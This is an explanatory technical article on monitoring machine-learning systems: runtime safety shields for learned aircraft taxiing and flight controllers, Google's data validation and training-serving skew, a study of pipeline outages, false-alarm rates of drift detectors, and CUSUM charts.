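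In a simulated version of the taxiing task, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the safe range of cross-track error into five bands and that of heading error into three. For each image, a statistical method gives a set of bands that probably contains the true one. A shield then permits only actions that are safe for every band in the set. This doesn't require a second position sensor, but engineers have to repeat the calibration after each retraining because the probabilities apply to the network on which they were calibrated.

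Because the position check ignores the network, it doesn't measure how well the network works. On a wide runway, the aircraft could repeatedly drift 4 metres from the centreline, far outside Boeing's 1.5 metres, without setting off an alarm. The network could also give wrong estimates for several minutes before the aircraft came near the edge. This doesn't compromise safety, but an operator who wants to know whether the model has got worse needs a different metric, such as the number of SLOW and HALT commands per kilometre.

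### What the monitor depends on

The monitor has to get its position from something that does not fail along with the network. At the runway crossing, where TaxiNet lost the markings, a monitor that detects painted lines would probably lose them too, and a dirty camera lens could affect both. GPS does not depend on the markings, but errors accumulate when a program adds up velocities. A sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s becomes 3 metres after 30 seconds. The inertial monitor drifts faster because its error grows with the square of the time. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes 4.5 metres after 30 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

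The vision monitor regularly corrects the GPS position, which makes the two monitors less independent. If the vision monitor mistakes a line on the crossing runway for the centreline, the GPS monitor may then make the same error. Choosing the most confident monitor doesn't help if that monitor is wrong. A more cautious rule would stop the aircraft whenever any monitor reported danger, but it would cause more false alarms.

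The system also needs a safe action to fall back on. Taxiing is an easy case because the aircraft can usually stop. But an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks others, and one of Cofer's two safety requirements was to minimise unnecessary stops there. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a German design for cargo drones that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a populated one. Ending the flight is acceptable only because few people are below and nobody is on board.

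Switching early also leaves the aircraft less room to stray. Suppose that a taxiway leaves 3 metres on each side of the wheels and that the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position may be wrong by 1 metre. At 10 m/s with a heading 3 degrees off, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.6 metres, so the aircraft can stray only 0.4 metres before it has to stop. A better sensor or a lower speed would help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes letting the safe and learned parts exchange information so that the system falls back less often. This closer connection could let errors in the learned part affect the safe one in new ways, so engineers would need to verify the exchange too.

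### The standard, and learned pilots in real aircraft

The current aviation standard for this design is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM. It distinguishes two limits. The aircraft must never cross the "predefined bounds", such as the edge of the runway. The fallback takes over at the "trigger threshold", which lies inside those bounds, like the 1.6 metres in the example. If the aircraft crosses the predefined bounds, the whole safety system has failed, whatever the network did.

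The standard also requires designers to identify the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and those in which at least one fallback can deal with it. They may use the system only in conditions that meet both requirements. For a taxiing aircraft with no GPS and no visible markings, this would mean stopping before the inertial estimate had drifted too far. Designers should also prevent rapid switching between the learned system and the fallback, for instance by returning control to the learned system only when the margin is well above the threshold. The standard calls for an "acceptable" false alarm rate but leaves the figure to each aircraft's specification.

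Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the US aviation regulator, explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the learned component would otherwise have needed. Verification is still difficult, but these programs are small enough to make it feasible. According to ASTM, a manufacturer can then upgrade the unverified component after certification with few changes to the approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, backed up first by an automatic fallback and then by the human pilot. Following the standard is not enough by itself to get a regulator's approval. *GURU* lists a joint American and European process standard for learned components in aircraft as still in development.

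The most advanced flights with this kind of protection are military. The US Air Force's X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that learned programs can fly. According to the trade publication The Air Current, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor over 200 limits. It also reports that the Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team can update the programs with flight data and fly them again within hours without safety problems. Checks that don't depend on the model should allow such quick updates, though this is the laboratory's own account of its work.

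In April 2026 the aircraft used a learned program to find and intercept another aircraft with an infrared sensor, Kohler reports for the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Safety pilots have also flown with a switch to disengage the program, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that they did not need it during earlier dogfight tests. These results are encouraging, but a completed intercept tests the learned program more than the safety trips. Judging the trips would require a record of each time they took control and whether the aircraft was in danger.

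## Google's checks on the data flowing into its models

Engineers usually know what each field of a model's incoming data should contain, and a simple program can check that. This is useful because most learning systems have no physical limit, like the edge of a runway, that a program could check instead. If a model recommends apps in an online store, no such limit separates good recommendations from bad ones, and the store may wait days to learn whether people kept the apps they installed.

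*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the program Google built to check the data flowing into its models. Hundreds of Google's product teams were using it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. Google has released the program as open-source software called TensorFlow Data Validation. Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues (2020) explain in *TensorFlow Data Validation* that these checks matter because errors in the data can make a model worse whichever algorithm a team uses.

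### One day's batch

A hypothetical app store trains its model every night on the previous day's records, one for each app it showed to a user. The watchdog program first computes statistics for each field: how many records contain it, the smallest, largest and average number, and how often each text value occurs. This summary is short even when the batch is very large, so the later steps take little compute.

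The program then compares the summary with a schema, which lists each field's type, whether it must be present and which values it may take. Writing a schema by hand for hundreds of fields would be tedious, so the program drafts one from an early batch of data and engineers correct it. They need to read the draft because a schema made from faulty data will accept the same faults in later batches.

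Each mismatch is an anomaly, and the program describes it in words:

| Field | Schema | Today's batch | Reported anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Phone, tablet or desktop | 2% of records have "watch" | Unexpected value "watch" in 2% of records |
| Country | Present in at least 99% of records | Present in 71% | Field missing from 29% of records |
| Price in cents | Whole number | Some records have "4.99" | Wrong type: expected a whole number |

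An engineer now has to change either the data or the schema. If the store has just started selling apps for watches, the data are right and the engineer adds "watch" to the schema. This stops the alarm, but the current model was trained without watch data and may do badly on it until it is retrained. If the country field is suddenly missing from 29% of records, a logging program is probably broken, and the engineer repairs the data instead.

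Loosening the schema is the quickest way to silence an alarm. Google's teams therefore keep schemas under version control, as they do with code, so that colleagues can see who allowed a new value and when. A team can also delay the nightly training until someone has dealt with the anomalies. The store then runs on yesterday's model for another day, which usually does little harm.

Engineers can also use the schema to test the training code. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of a number, assuming it is always positive, but the schema permits zero. A test program can generate artificial records that fit the schema, including some with a zero, and the training code fails on them before a real zero arrives.

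### Measuring a change in the mix

A batch can satisfy the schema and still look quite different from the day before. For fields with categories, Zinkevich and colleagues measure the change by the largest difference in any category's share. If pᵢ is the share of category i in one batch and qᵢ its share in the other, the distance is

d(p, q) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Here is an example with three categories:

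| Device | Yesterday | Today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Tablet | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Desktop | 30% | 37% | 7 points |

The distance is 0.08. If the team set the threshold at 0.05, the alarm goes off. The message can include the category that triggered it, phones, which fell from 60% to 52%.

A significance test, which estimates how likely a difference of this size would be if nothing had really changed, is less useful here because almost every difference is significant in a very large sample. Suppose the store collects 100 million records a day and the share of phones moves from 50.00% to 50.03%. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.007 percentage points. The observed change is over four times as large, so a standard test would report it, although it is too small to need an engineer's attention. At this scale, engineers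 need to know whether a change is large enough to matter, and people can judge that more easily with a limit of five percentage points than with the more abstract measures of distance that statisticians use.

The measure is unreliable on small samples, where random variation can look like a real change. With only 1,000 records a day, about half of them from phones, chance alone typically moves the phone share by 2.2 points from one day to the next, so a threshold of one point would set off an alarm on most days.

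It can also miss a large change that is spread over many categories. Suppose a store has 100 types of app, each with 1% of the traffic, and overnight 50 of them disappear while the other 50 double their share. Half of the traffic has moved, but each category's share has changed by only one percentage point, so the distance is 0.01.

A program that always compares today's data with yesterday's can also miss slow changes. A share that falls by one percentage point a day never crosses a five-point threshold, even after it has fallen by 30 points in a month. Comparing each batch with a fixed older one too would catch this, but would also raise more alarms about ordinary growth and seasonal changes.

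### When training and live use disagree

Training-serving skew arises when a system computes a field one way for training and another way for live use. Often one program prepares the training data overnight and another, written for speed, prepares the same fields while a user waits. Someone can easily introduce skew by improving one program and forgetting to update the other.

The two programs can also get different values for the same field because they run at different times. Suppose a field counts an app's installs. The count is 100 when the store shows the app to a user, and 130 when the training program looks it up that night. The 130 may include the install that the model is supposed to predict. The model then learns to rely on information it will not have in live use.

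To find skew, the watchdog needs a log of the values that the live model received. It matches each logged record with the corresponding training record and compares them field by field. If it cannot match individual records, it can still compare the distributions of the logged and training values, using the distance above.

Zinkevich and colleagues report a case of this from the team behind recommendations in the Google Play app store. The team found that a few fields the model had learned to use were always present in the training data but always missing from the live logs. A missing field might well have crashed a conventional program, but the model only produced a somewhat worse ranking, and users still saw a page full of apps.

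In a test on live users, removing the skew raised the app install rate from the store's main page by 2%. That is a lot for such a large store, but a 2% loss would be hard to spot on a chart of daily installs, which probably vary by more than that between a Tuesday and a Saturday. Zinkevich and colleagues don't say when the fault began, so the detection delay is unknown. This is better evidence than most in this field because the live test measured the fault's effect on installs, not just whether an alarm went off.

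A field that is stuck at one value is harder to find when the model keeps learning. Zinkevich and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an engineer tidies up the code of a live system and introduces a bug. For some users, a number fetched from another server now comes back as −1, an error code. The model treats −1 as an ordinary number, so its predictions for those users get worse. The live records become the next day's training data, and the next model learns from the −1s too.

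Whether a watchdog catches this depends on what it compares the data with. A check for skew between matching records finds nothing, because the training data are a faithful copy of the faulty live data. A comparison with the previous day may raise an alarm on the first day, if the bug affects enough users. By the second day both batches contain the −1s and the alarm stops, so an engineer could easily think the problem has gone away. A schema that requires the number to be zero or more raises the alarm every day until somebody fixes the bug, because the schema does not update itself from the data. But this works only if somebody has written that minimum into the schema, since −1 passes a schema that requires only a whole number.

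### What the alarms found at Google

Zinkevich and colleagues also counted the anomalies in Google's pipelines (the chains of programs that turn raw data into a trained model) over 30 days. The most common anomaly was a new field that nobody had added to the schema, which occurred in about 10% of pipelines. Unexpected category values and missing fields each occurred in about 6%, and a whole day's data failed to arrive in about 3%. Values of the wrong type were rare. For most kinds of anomaly, the alarm had stopped in more than half of the affected pipelines by the end of the 30 days.

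Engineers apparently acted on most of the alarms, which is a reasonable sign that the messages were useful. It is weaker evidence that the alarms found real faults, because an alarm stops whether someone repairs the data or loosens the schema to accept it, and a new field is often not a fault. The count also excludes faults that the program missed.

Engineers at Meta later tried similar existing methods on the company's data and found none that had both few false alarms and few misses. In a case study on Instagram's data, their own method averaged 2.1 times the baseline's precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. Checking data against the schema produces fewer false alarms than a statistical comparison, because a field is either present or missing, but an outdated schema still causes many.

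### Years of outages in one pipeline

Bad data is only one cause of failure. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of the largest and oldest continuously running learning pipelines at Google, where both worked on reliability. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the system's work was distributed over many machines that had to coordinate. Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning.

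Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 outages (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. Some came from errors in the program that schedules the work, and others from pipelines that joined data from several sources incorrectly or used the wrong data structure.

*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives slightly different figures for the same study. It reports that 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, which leaves at least 30% that were faults any large program might have. Huyen's count would leave 37.5% for machine learning, and the difference may come from outages with mixed causes.

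The pattern plausibly holds for other pipelines too. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on reliable machine learning that Underwood co-wrote, lists the most common failures of training pipelines, including missing data, badly formatted data, bugs, wrong settings, and shortages of computing resources. All of these also occur in data pipelines that train no model.

But the study probably undercounts subtle failures. An outage is counted only if somebody noticed and reported it, and people notice a stopped pipeline far more reliably than a ranking that is 2% worse. Underwood (2021) remarks in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first detected in public. Counting outages also does not measure the harm they cause. Huyen thinks that failures specific to machine learning, though fewer, can be more dangerous because they are harder to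 find and fix, and expects their share to grow as the ordinary tools improve.

### Where to put the watchdogs

If well over half of the recorded outages had ordinary causes, a team with no monitoring should probably begin with ordinary watchdogs that check whether last night's training job finished, whether all the data arrived, and whether the version now running is the one the team meant to release. Huyen lists the accidental release of an older version of a model among the typical failures, and even a perfect schema check on the new version's data would not reveal it.

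A stalled pipeline is also hard to notice at first, because the last good model keeps serving predictions. McGlohon points out that when no new model reaches the live system, its predictions slowly get worse and users eventually lose trust in it. Tracking the age of the model in service is a suitable check. If the store trains every night, an alarm at 36 hours would catch one missed run. A second alarm, on the age of the newest training record, would catch a job that runs on time but uses old data.

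McGlohon recommends checks at several further points, each of which suits different faults:

- Before release, a staging environment, which is a copy of the live system without real users, can reveal software and settings that slow the system down or break it.
- Between the data and the training, checks for anomalies can stop a batch with a missing or malformed field.
- Between the training and the release, a test on records with known answers can stop a bad model, whatever made it bad.
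- After release, an easy rollback limits how long a fault lasts if it got past everything else.

A schema check is most useful just before training, when it can stop a bad batch of data from reaching the model. The same check is also worth running on live inputs, because a field can disappear between training runs.

The data that configure a system need such a check too. On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services began rejecting customers' requests around the world. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which reproduces Google's first analysis, an automated process had sent an invalid update that went out globally to the system that enforces customers' quotas (usage limits). Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. Most regions were back within two hours, and the whole incident lasted three. The update turned out to contain blank fields, which crashed the program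 that read them.

A rule that these fields must not be blank would have blocked the update. No learned model was at fault, and in a way this made the problem easier to find, because the program crashed and customers knew within minutes. A recommendation model would probably have accepted the blank fields and kept running, with slightly worse recommendations. A canary release in one region would have exposed the crash quickly, but might not have exposed the drop in recommendation quality.

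Huyen quotes an estimate from the technical head of a monitoring company that human errors cause about 80% of the drifts his service detects. This is one vendor's guess, but it is consistent with the outage study and is another reason not to let a drift alarm trigger retraining automatically.

### Valid values that are wrong

In 2026 Naveed and colleagues cited TensorFlow Data Validation as an example of mature support for checking data at scale. Such a program still misses wrong values that fit the schema and barely change the statistics.

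A few sellers in the app store might start sending prices in euros instead of cents, so an app listed at 499 would now be listed at 5. Both are whole numbers within the permitted range. A check on the average price would catch the change immediately if every seller made it at once, but if these sellers account for only 1% of the records, the average barely moves. The model would still treat their apps as nearly free.

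An incorrect join can be even harder to see. If the pipeline attaches each user's history to the wrong user, every field still contains the same values in the same proportions, so the distance between yesterday's data and today's is zero. The model receives nonsense, but no check that examines one field at a time can detect the error. The watchdog has to compare fields, for example by checking that no user installed an app before opening an account.

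A similar fault affected Google's map data in October 2026, when an update left out some of the links between street addresses and their regions, according to a Google notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Outage History*. Users got incomplete or wrongly localised addresses. Engineers stopped further updates and started a rollback, which they expected to take several hours because they had to regenerate and verify the data in stages. This fault was also in a database rather than a learning system, but a model trained on those addresses would have learned from the incomplete data without raising an error.

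The answers a model learns from can also be valid but wrong. A store that trains on clicks has to decide how long to wait before it records "no click". Huyen cites a study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most clicks on adverts came within five minutes but some came hours later. If the nightly batch closes too soon, it records these late clicks as "no click". That is a valid value, and if the batch always closes at the same time, its share of the records does not change from day to day.

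Sometimes a value is still valid but its meaning has changed. In Huyen's example, people who searched for "Wuhan" in 2019 mostly wanted travel information, but after the outbreak of COVID-19 they wanted to know about the origin of the virus. The schema would not catch this change because the spelling is the same. A jump in the number of searches might set off an alarm, but the alarm would show only that the word had become more common, not that people now wanted different results. Changes inside a company can have the same effect. For example, one team might redefine an "active user" from someone who visited in the past month to someone who visited in the past week without telling the team whose model uses the field.

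Comparing predictions with what happened would reveal many of these errors, but only after the label delay, which varies widely. A predicted travel time can be checked at the end of the trip. A bank typically gives customers one to three months to dispute a card payment, so a fraud model could pass its nightly data checks for up to three months before the bank learned how much fraud had got through. In the meantime, the bank can send invented payments with known answers through the live system, much as the No. 4 ESS exchange placed test calls to itself. This would expose an incorrect join within minutes if the test payments pass through the same join. It would not help much with a new kind of fraud, because whoever wrote the test payments would not have known about it.

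## An experiment on false alarms from drift detectors

Before the correct answers arrive, a team can use a drift detector, a program that checks whether a model's inputs still look like its training data. Banks routinely make this check on credit models because it can take a year to see which borrowers default, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Google's drift detector works on very large batches, where chance differences are tiny. Many systems receive only a few hundred records a day, so chance alone can make two batches look quite different.

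Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five common detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The experiment used Adult Income, a public set of about 30,000 American census records with 14 fields, such as age and education. On each simulated day, a program drew between 50 and 500 records at random from a fixed reference set and compared them with that set, so every alarm was false. Each run lasted 30 days, and Singh repeated each setting with five random seeds (starting points for the random draws).

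### Two measures on a small example

The population stability index (PSI) divides a field into bins and compares the share of records in each. If pᵢ is the share of bin i in the reference data and qᵢ its share in today's batch, then

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses cumulative shares instead. If F(x) is the share of reference records with a value of at most x, and G(x) is the same share for today's batch, then

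KS = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

Here are both on invented ages:

| Age | Reference | Today | PSI term | Reference, cumulative | Today, cumulative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 28 to 36 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 50% | 35% | 0.15 |
| 37 to 47 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 | 75% | 65% | 0.10 |
| 48 and over | 25% | 35% | 0.034 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The PSI is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.105, and the KS statistic is the largest gap, 0.15. (On the exact ages the gap could be a little larger, since the table checks only three cut-off points.)

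Most banks judge whether a PSI of 0.105 is large using a rule that the credit analyst Edward Lewis published in 1994. Under this rule, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) call these limits arbitrary because they don't depend on the number of records. Singh used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, another common choice.

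A KS detector normally converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5 percent. With a large reference sample, the alarm goes off when the gap exceeds roughly 1.36/√n, where n is the batch size. The limit is 0.19 for 50 records and 0.10 for 200, so the gap of 0.15 in the example would set off an alarm in the larger batch but not in the smaller one. The PSI threshold stays at 0.2 for both batch sizes.

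KS also assumes that the values have an order. Singh replaced categories such as occupation with code numbers, so for those fields the result depends partly on which occupation happened to get which number.

The other three detectors look at all 14 fields together:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how similar records are to each other. If both batches come from the same source, a record should on average be as similar to records in the other batch as to those in its own.
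- Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates how much more common each kind of record is in one batch than in the other, and adds up the squared differences.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell today's records from the reference records. The alarm goes off if the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random record from today above a random reference record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

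MMD and LSDD are called "kernel" tests after the similarity function they use. To judge whether a difference is large, the program shuffles the records between the two groups 100 times and checks how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one.

### Alarms when nothing had changed

This table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, for the standard version of each detector:

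| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |

With 50 records a day, the PSI detector raised an alarm every day. Engineers would soon ignore it or switch it off, a problem known as alarm fatigue, which prompted Singh's experiment.

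An example with ten equal bins and a batch of 50 shows why. Each bin should contain five records, but counts of three or seven are common. Suppose five bins have three records and five have seven. Each bin with three adds (0.06 − 0.10) ln(0.6), or 0.020, and each bin with seven adds (0.14 − 0.10) ln(1.4), or 0.013. Chance alone can therefore produce a total of 0.17, close to the threshold.

For small differences, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, so PSI is close to the sum of (q − p)²/p. Under random sampling, (q − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p leaves (1 − p)/n for each bin, and since the shares add up to one, the sum over B bins is (B − 1)/n. With ten bins, that is 9/n, or 0.18 at n = 50 and 0.045 at n = 200.

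This agrees with the original work on the subject. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, set out to replace the rules of thumb with proper statistics, in a dissertation supervised by Joshua Naranjo. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, restate the result that the two later published:

PSI ≈ χ²(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m),

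where m is the size of the reference sample and χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable, a standard random quantity whose average is B − 1. When m is very large, the average PSI is again (B − 1)/n.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu also checked the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples and got an average PSI of 0.0183, against a predicted 0.0180. There is an error somewhere, because the formula gives 0.036 for the sample sizes they state, 500 and 500. Their numbers fit samples of 1,000 each, or samples of 500 compared with a fixed reference. Potgieter and colleagues ran a simulation with a fixed reference and ten equal bins. With no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches of 50 but only 0.9% of batches of 100.

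The formula accounts for Singh's result at 50 records but not at 100 or 150. With 50 records, a single field has about a 35% chance of reaching 0.2, so at least one of 14 independent fields would do so almost every day. With 100 records, the chance per field falls to 1.8%, which would give about 7 alarm days in 30, but Singh found 29. With 150 records, the formula would give 0.2 alarm days, but Singh found 12.2.

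Uneven bins are a likely reason. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected records per bin and no empty bins, which is difficult with the census data. Most people have no capital gains, for example, so that field does not divide into ten equal bins. PSI is also undefined when a bin is empty, so programs often assign the bin a tiny share, such as 0.0001. If a bin that should hold 2% of the records is empty, this substitution alone adds 0.105 to the PSI. Such a bin is empty in 13% of batches of 100, 5% of batches of 150 and 2% of batches of 200. Singh does not say how the program treated empty bins, so this explanation remains a guess.

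It is safe to conclude that a fixed PSI threshold is useless for batches of about 50 records, since the theory and an independent simulation agree. The improvement above roughly 200 records is less general, because it would take larger batches with more bins or fields, and perhaps smaller ones if the bins are well filled.

A fixed threshold can also be too high. In the simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, when there was a moderate real shift (a true PSI of 0.1), the measured PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of batches of 50 records but in only 0.03% of batches of 500. A bank with more data was therefore much less likely to detect the same shift. The chi-square formula gives a threshold that adapts to the batch size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the PSI of a batch of n records exceeds 16.9/n by chance only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.34 for 50 records and 0.034 for 500.

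But in a very large batch, this would set off alarms over trivial differences, as Google found with significance tests. Potgieter and colleagues therefore suggest that a bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate in any one bin, say five percentage points, and then test whether the shift exceeds that. This test is close to Google's measure, but it also allows for chance.

### Fourteen tests a day

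The low KS figures look reassuring, but they are too low to be right for the test that Singh describes. A test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm on 5 percent of days by design. With 14 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51,

so the detector should have raised an alarm on about 15 days in 30. It did so on 0.4 days or fewer. The census fields are not independent, and KS is cautious when many records share the same value, so the true figure would be lower than 15. But testing age alone would give about 1.5 days.

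The usual remedy for repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 14 fields the level is 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day to at most 5 percent. Singh gives the corrected level as 0.007, which is about 0.05/7, the right value for seven fields, not 14.

Singh also reports that the correction substantially reduces false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD, but the paper's tables contradict this. For all three detectors, the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical at all ten batch sizes, including the standard deviations. The correction may well make real drift harder to detect, as Singh claims, but the experiment doesn't support this either, because the detection table contains only uncorrected versions.

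The software may explain part of this. Singh lists Seldon's alibi-detect library among the tools used, and its KS detector applies the Bonferroni correction by default. A "standard" KS run with this library would therefore already be corrected, which would lower the expected number of alarm days from 15 to at most 1.5. That is still several times what Singh found.

Five runs of 30 days at ten batch sizes make 1,500 simulated days per detector. The averages in the tables imply that KS raised an alarm on 11 of these days, LSDD on 17 and MMD on 9, or between 0.6% and 1.1% of days. These rates are close to the stated corrected level of 0.7% and far from 5%. The program may have used the 0.7% level for both rows, with the library then correcting KS a second time. The tables don't show whether this happened, so the figures are not reliable evidence of an uncorrected test's false alarm rate.

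MMD and LSDD didn't need a correction for 14 fields, because each tests all the fields together once a day. At the 5 percent level, a single daily test still gives about 18 false alarms a year.

A team can choose a less strict correction that controls the false discovery rate. According to Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* page, Bonferroni limits the probability of even one false positive, while this method limits the expected fraction of findings that are false. The less strict method helps when several fields have changed and the team wants to find most of them. On a day when nothing has changed, every finding is false, so the method is only slightly less strict than Bonferroni.

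Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms than Singh's simulation, whichever correction is used. The simulated days differ only by chance, whereas real customers behave differently at weekends and on holidays. A statistical test would correctly detect these differences, but the alarms would still be false because an engineer would have nothing to fix.

### How well the detectors found real drift

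Singh then made the people in the batches older, by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, with the change arriving gradually over ten days. This table gives the share of those ten days on which each detector raised an alarm, with 200 records a day:

| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | Days to first alarm (20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 2.6 |
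| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |

A detector could hardly get a perfect score, because people were only slightly older on the first day. If the shift grew evenly, a 5-year shift was only half a year on day one, and a KS score of 30% could mean that the detector caught only the last three days.

PSI seems better than KS at finding the smallest shift, but it also raised eight times as many false alarms at this batch size (1.6 days, against 0.2 for KS). A detector with a looser threshold always finds more. For a fair comparison, Singh would have had to set the thresholds so that both detectors raised the same number of false alarms, and KS would then probably have done better.

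MMD missed even a 20-year shift in age. Singh attributes this to its default settings. Another possible cause is that one of the census fields, a statistical weight, has values in the hundreds of thousands. If the fields weren't rescaled, a 20-year difference in age would barely affect how similar two records are. Either way, MMD's near-absence of false alarms is weak evidence in its favor, because a detector that rarely raises any alarm will also raise few false ones.

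These scores come from one shifted field in one dataset. KS and PSI examine each field separately, so they are well suited to detecting a shift in age alone. Like Google's field-by-field checks, they would miss an incorrect join. A detector that examines all the fields at once could in principle find it.

### Adding up evidence over several days

All five detectors test each day's batch separately, so they may not raise an alarm even if the batches are slightly unusual three days in a row. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, adds up these small deviations.

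The chart needs the metric's normal average μ and standard deviation σ (the typical size of its random variation). It converts each value x into y = (x − μ)/σ and updates a running sum:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k).

The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance subtracted at every step, usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to detect. In normal operation, the allowance keeps returning the sum to zero. After a lasting rise, most values exceed the allowance and the sum climbs. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall.

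The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a series with μ = 50, σ = 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The values could be a model's daily number of errors. Its average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from day 8:

| Day | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
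| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

On day 8, for example, C is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The sum passes 5 on day 12, the fifth day of the higher error count. A conventional chart that raises an alarm only when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average (here, above 65) would not have raised one at any point.

The two kinds of chart have different strengths, which the chapter compares by their average run length, the average number of values before an alarm:

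| Shift in the average | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts about four times faster than the simple rule, with fewer false alarms. The simple rule is slightly faster at detecting a large, sudden shift, so many operators run both.

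With an average of 465 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one within a year is still roughly 54%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes three guarantees for a monitor: a minimum average run length, a limit on the probability of a false alarm by a given date, and a limit on that probability for as long as the monitor runs. A team should know which one its supplier is offering. Running 14 independent charts of this kind would produce a false alarm about every 33 days.

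Raising h reduces false alarms and lengthens the detection delay. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing models that predict patients' health risks, reports what this costs in practice. Its experiment covered 16 diseases with three random seeds each, or 48 runs, and introduced a shift halfway through each run:

| Threshold | False alarms | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected |
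|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 59 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods |
| 6 standard deviations | 27 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods |
| 8 standard deviations | 11 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods |

Doubling the threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms but caused three more missed shifts and about one and a half periods of extra delay. That trade is worthwhile if a period is a day, but not if it is a quarter. At the lowest threshold, all 59 false alarms came from 11 of the 48 runs, perhaps because the program had estimated the normal level in those runs badly from too little data.

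The normal level is especially hard to set for a system that keeps learning. Each retraining may change the average error count, so someone has to decide whether to estimate μ again. If the program re-estimates μ after every update, a model that gets slightly worse each night always looks normal compared with the night before. If it never re-estimates μ, the chart will eventually raise an alarm about a change the team made on purpose.

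The detectors in Seldon's library can also compare new data with either a fixed reference or the most recent records. Using only the most recent records can hide a slow change, as it can in Google's day-to-day comparisons.

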